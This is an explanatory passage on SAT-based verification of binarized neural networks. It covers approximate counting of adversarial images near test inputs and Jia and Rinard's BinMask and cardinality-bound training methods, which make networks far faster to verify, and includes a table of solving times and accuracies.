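Approximate counting estimates the number of solutions without listing them all. The program adds random parity constraints, each of which requires the number of true values in a random set of variables to be odd or requires it to be even. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions. If 30 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 30 × 2²⁰, or about 31 million. With the settings in these experiments, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%.

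Baluta and colleagues used a program that translated networks into clauses to estimate how many images near a test image were adversarial. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, they estimated that an average of 561 of the 5,051 images within two pixel flips were adversarial (11%), as were 22% of the 75 million images exactly five flips away. For the largest networks, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, 17 of the 30 counts for five flips didn't finish within the limit of 24 hours per formula.

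Yang and colleagues' counter handles neurons natively and certifies its results, except for the random choices. Within 5,000 seconds, it produced checked counts for 827 of the 960 problems (86%), while an earlier certified counter that works on clauses produced them for 41. On the problems both completed, Yang and colleagues' counter was 218 times faster. The earlier counter's certificates are very large because they record a value for every auxiliary variable in each solution listed.

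### Training a network to be easy to verify

Jia and Rinard also changed how the networks are trained. A weight of 0 removes an input from a neuron, so researchers had already tried to speed up verification by training networks with many zero weights. The usual method sets all weights below some cutoff to 0. In convolutional networks, this removes most of the weights in the large later layers but leaves the early, convolutional layers dense. Jia and Rinard's alternative, BinMask, learns whether to keep each weight separately from learning its sign, and spreads the zeros more evenly across layers.

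Their second change, *cardinality bound decay*, keeps the neurons' thresholds low. They write each neuron as "at most b of n literals are true" and add a penalty during training when b exceeds 5. The output of a neuron with b = 3 is fixed once four literals are true, whereas a neuron with b = 150 can stay undecided through most of the search. If each literal is independently true with probability 1/2, the output is hardest to predict when b is about half of n.

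The table shows MiniSatCS's mean times on 40 MNIST images, with a limit of one hour per image. The budget was 0.1 for the small network and 0.3 for the large one.

| Network | Training | Weights equal to 0 | Mean seconds | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Usual cutoff | 81% | 756 | 97.6% |
| Small | BinMask | 84% | 0.002 | 97.4% |
| Large | BinMask | 82% | 2,443 | 98.9% |
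| Large | BinMask and low thresholds | 87% | 0.005 | 96.3% |

The two small networks have almost the same proportion of zeros and nearly the same accuracy. Convolutional weights act at many positions, so the number of connections is a better measure of the size of the verification problem. Based on the layer sizes, the first network has about 309,000 non-zero connections and the second about 71,000. The networks therefore differ in size by a factor of about four, while their verification times differ by a factor of several hundred thousand.

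For the large network, the penalty reduced the average bound from 148 to 2.7, which would also shrink a sequential counter in proportion. But the average bound doesn't reliably predict solving time either. Jia and Rinard trained two other large MNIST networks with average bounds of 4.3 and 3.8 and nearly the same share of zeros. Solving took an average of 886 seconds for the first and 0.66 seconds for the second. The largest bound was 146 in the first and 22 in the second, so a few neurons with high bounds may have caused most of the difference.

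Formula size therefore predicts solving time poorly, both between these networks and between the image collections of Narodytska and colleagues. Training also affects solving time for solvers other than MiniSatCS. On a small CIFAR-10 network, replacing the usual cutoff with BinMask reduced MiniSat's mean time from 327 to 4 seconds and Z3's from 412 to 0.6 seconds.

Training against adversarial examples also speeds up verification. When Jia and Rinard verified two small MNIST networks at the same perturbation budget of 0.3, the one trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 took 0.0006 seconds per image, and the one trained for 0.1 took 0.07 seconds. They suggest that a robust network reacts less to its inputs, which lets the solver learn simpler clauses.

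Low thresholds can greatly reduce accuracy on harder images. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the strongest penalty cut the mean solving time from 206 to 0.009 seconds, but accuracy on unchanged photographs fell from 54% to 35%.
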